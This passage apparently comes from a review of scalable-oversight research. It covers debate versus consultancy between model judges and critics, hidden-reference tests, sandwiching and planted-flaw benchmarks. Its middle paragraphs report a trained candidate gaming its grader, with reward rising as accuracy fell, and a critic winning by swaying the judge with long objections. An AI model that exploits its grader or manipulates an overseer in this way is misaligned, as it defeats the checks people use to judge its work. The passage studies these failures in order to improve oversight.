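|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

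(With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.)

Debate helped most in the two pairings with the largest capability gaps. It helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. The judge gpt-oss-20B tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. Among its correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem in at least 67% of cases under consultancy but in at most 31% with a critic. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

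A critique can partly substitute for a reference because it narrows what the judge has to check. If the critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge only has to trace the program on that input. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 fewer wrong solutions per hundred, without a matching rise in false rejections.

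Kenton and colleagues then used debate in training in 2026, where a candidate can learn to exploit its grader. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about two thirds of the mathematics problems itself. The candidate, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, began slightly below that level and soon passed it. With the judge's verdict alone as the reward, the candidate's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the reference answers gave 77.3%.

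At its peak, the run without references or a critic was less than five points behind the run with references. But that peak is hard to recognize, because a developer without correct answers can't see accuracy start to fall. Debate reduces this danger, but when critiques had no word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by swaying the judge with long objections. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also cut off some explanations that might have helped.

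People may make better use of debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people without specialist knowledge chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy brought no improvement. Model judges showed no consistent gain from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they were not really weak overseers on these questions.

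The best format may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. The comparison used only one pair of advising models.

### Hidden references as a test of the overseer

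All these debate experiments used questions with correct answers that only the researchers saw. The judge worked as it would have to on an open question, and the researchers then used the answers to measure how often it was right. In *sandwiching*, which uses the same idea, non-experts work with a model and researchers measure how close they come to experts. Testing oversight methods this way may be the most useful role for references in scalable oversight. A developer needs references only for a sample of tasks, and can compare several methods on that sample before relying on any of them. The developer can also use the sample to check whether the overseer is accurate enough to escape the factor-of-two limit on saving human labels.

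Researchers can create a hidden reference where none existed. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one deliberate flaw. A judge succeeds only if it picks the sounder version in both presentation orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. When models chose the flawed design, it tended to look more specific, transparent or conventional.

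A human check suggested that about 86% of the pairs were valid, so some of Opus 5's apparent errors may come from faults in the benchmark. If all its successes were on valid pairs, it solved about 91% of the valid pairs. Planting a flaw is much easier than finding one, so people can use this method to write tests they couldn't solve themselves. But the tests cover only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

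### Whether success on checkable tasks carries over

A hidden-reference test is informative about open questions only if the overseer and the candidate perform similarly on both kinds of question. Their performance may differ, because questions with references are the ones that people could settle, and they tend to have short answers or errors that are easy to demonstrate. Elasky and colleagues chose code and grid puzzles for this reason, and say they haven't shown that their findings extend to research ideas or experimental design.

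Comparisons across tasks also give little reassurance, because AI systems do well on some and poorly on others. At Anthropic, AI agents developed methods for reducing ten measurable alignment failures, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But in the same month, the best model on TASTE was only narrowly above chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers would prefer. Opus 5 did well at finding planted flaws but scored near chance on TASTE.

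This contrast doesn't isolate the effect of having a correct answer. A proposal can be free of methodological flaws and still not be worth pursuing, so finding flaws and judging promise may be different skills. The labels in TASTE are also noisier than those for planted flaws, and the models might have done better or worse against a perfect record of which projects turned out to be valuable.

A more direct test would have overseers give verdicts on questions that are open now but will be answered later, such as whether a planned experiment will replicate. Researchers could then compare accuracy on those with accuracy on similar questions that were already settled. This would measure how well success on settled questions carries over to open ones within a single kind of task. It would not cover questions that are never answered, for which the overseer would have to rely on the trend across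 the other questions.
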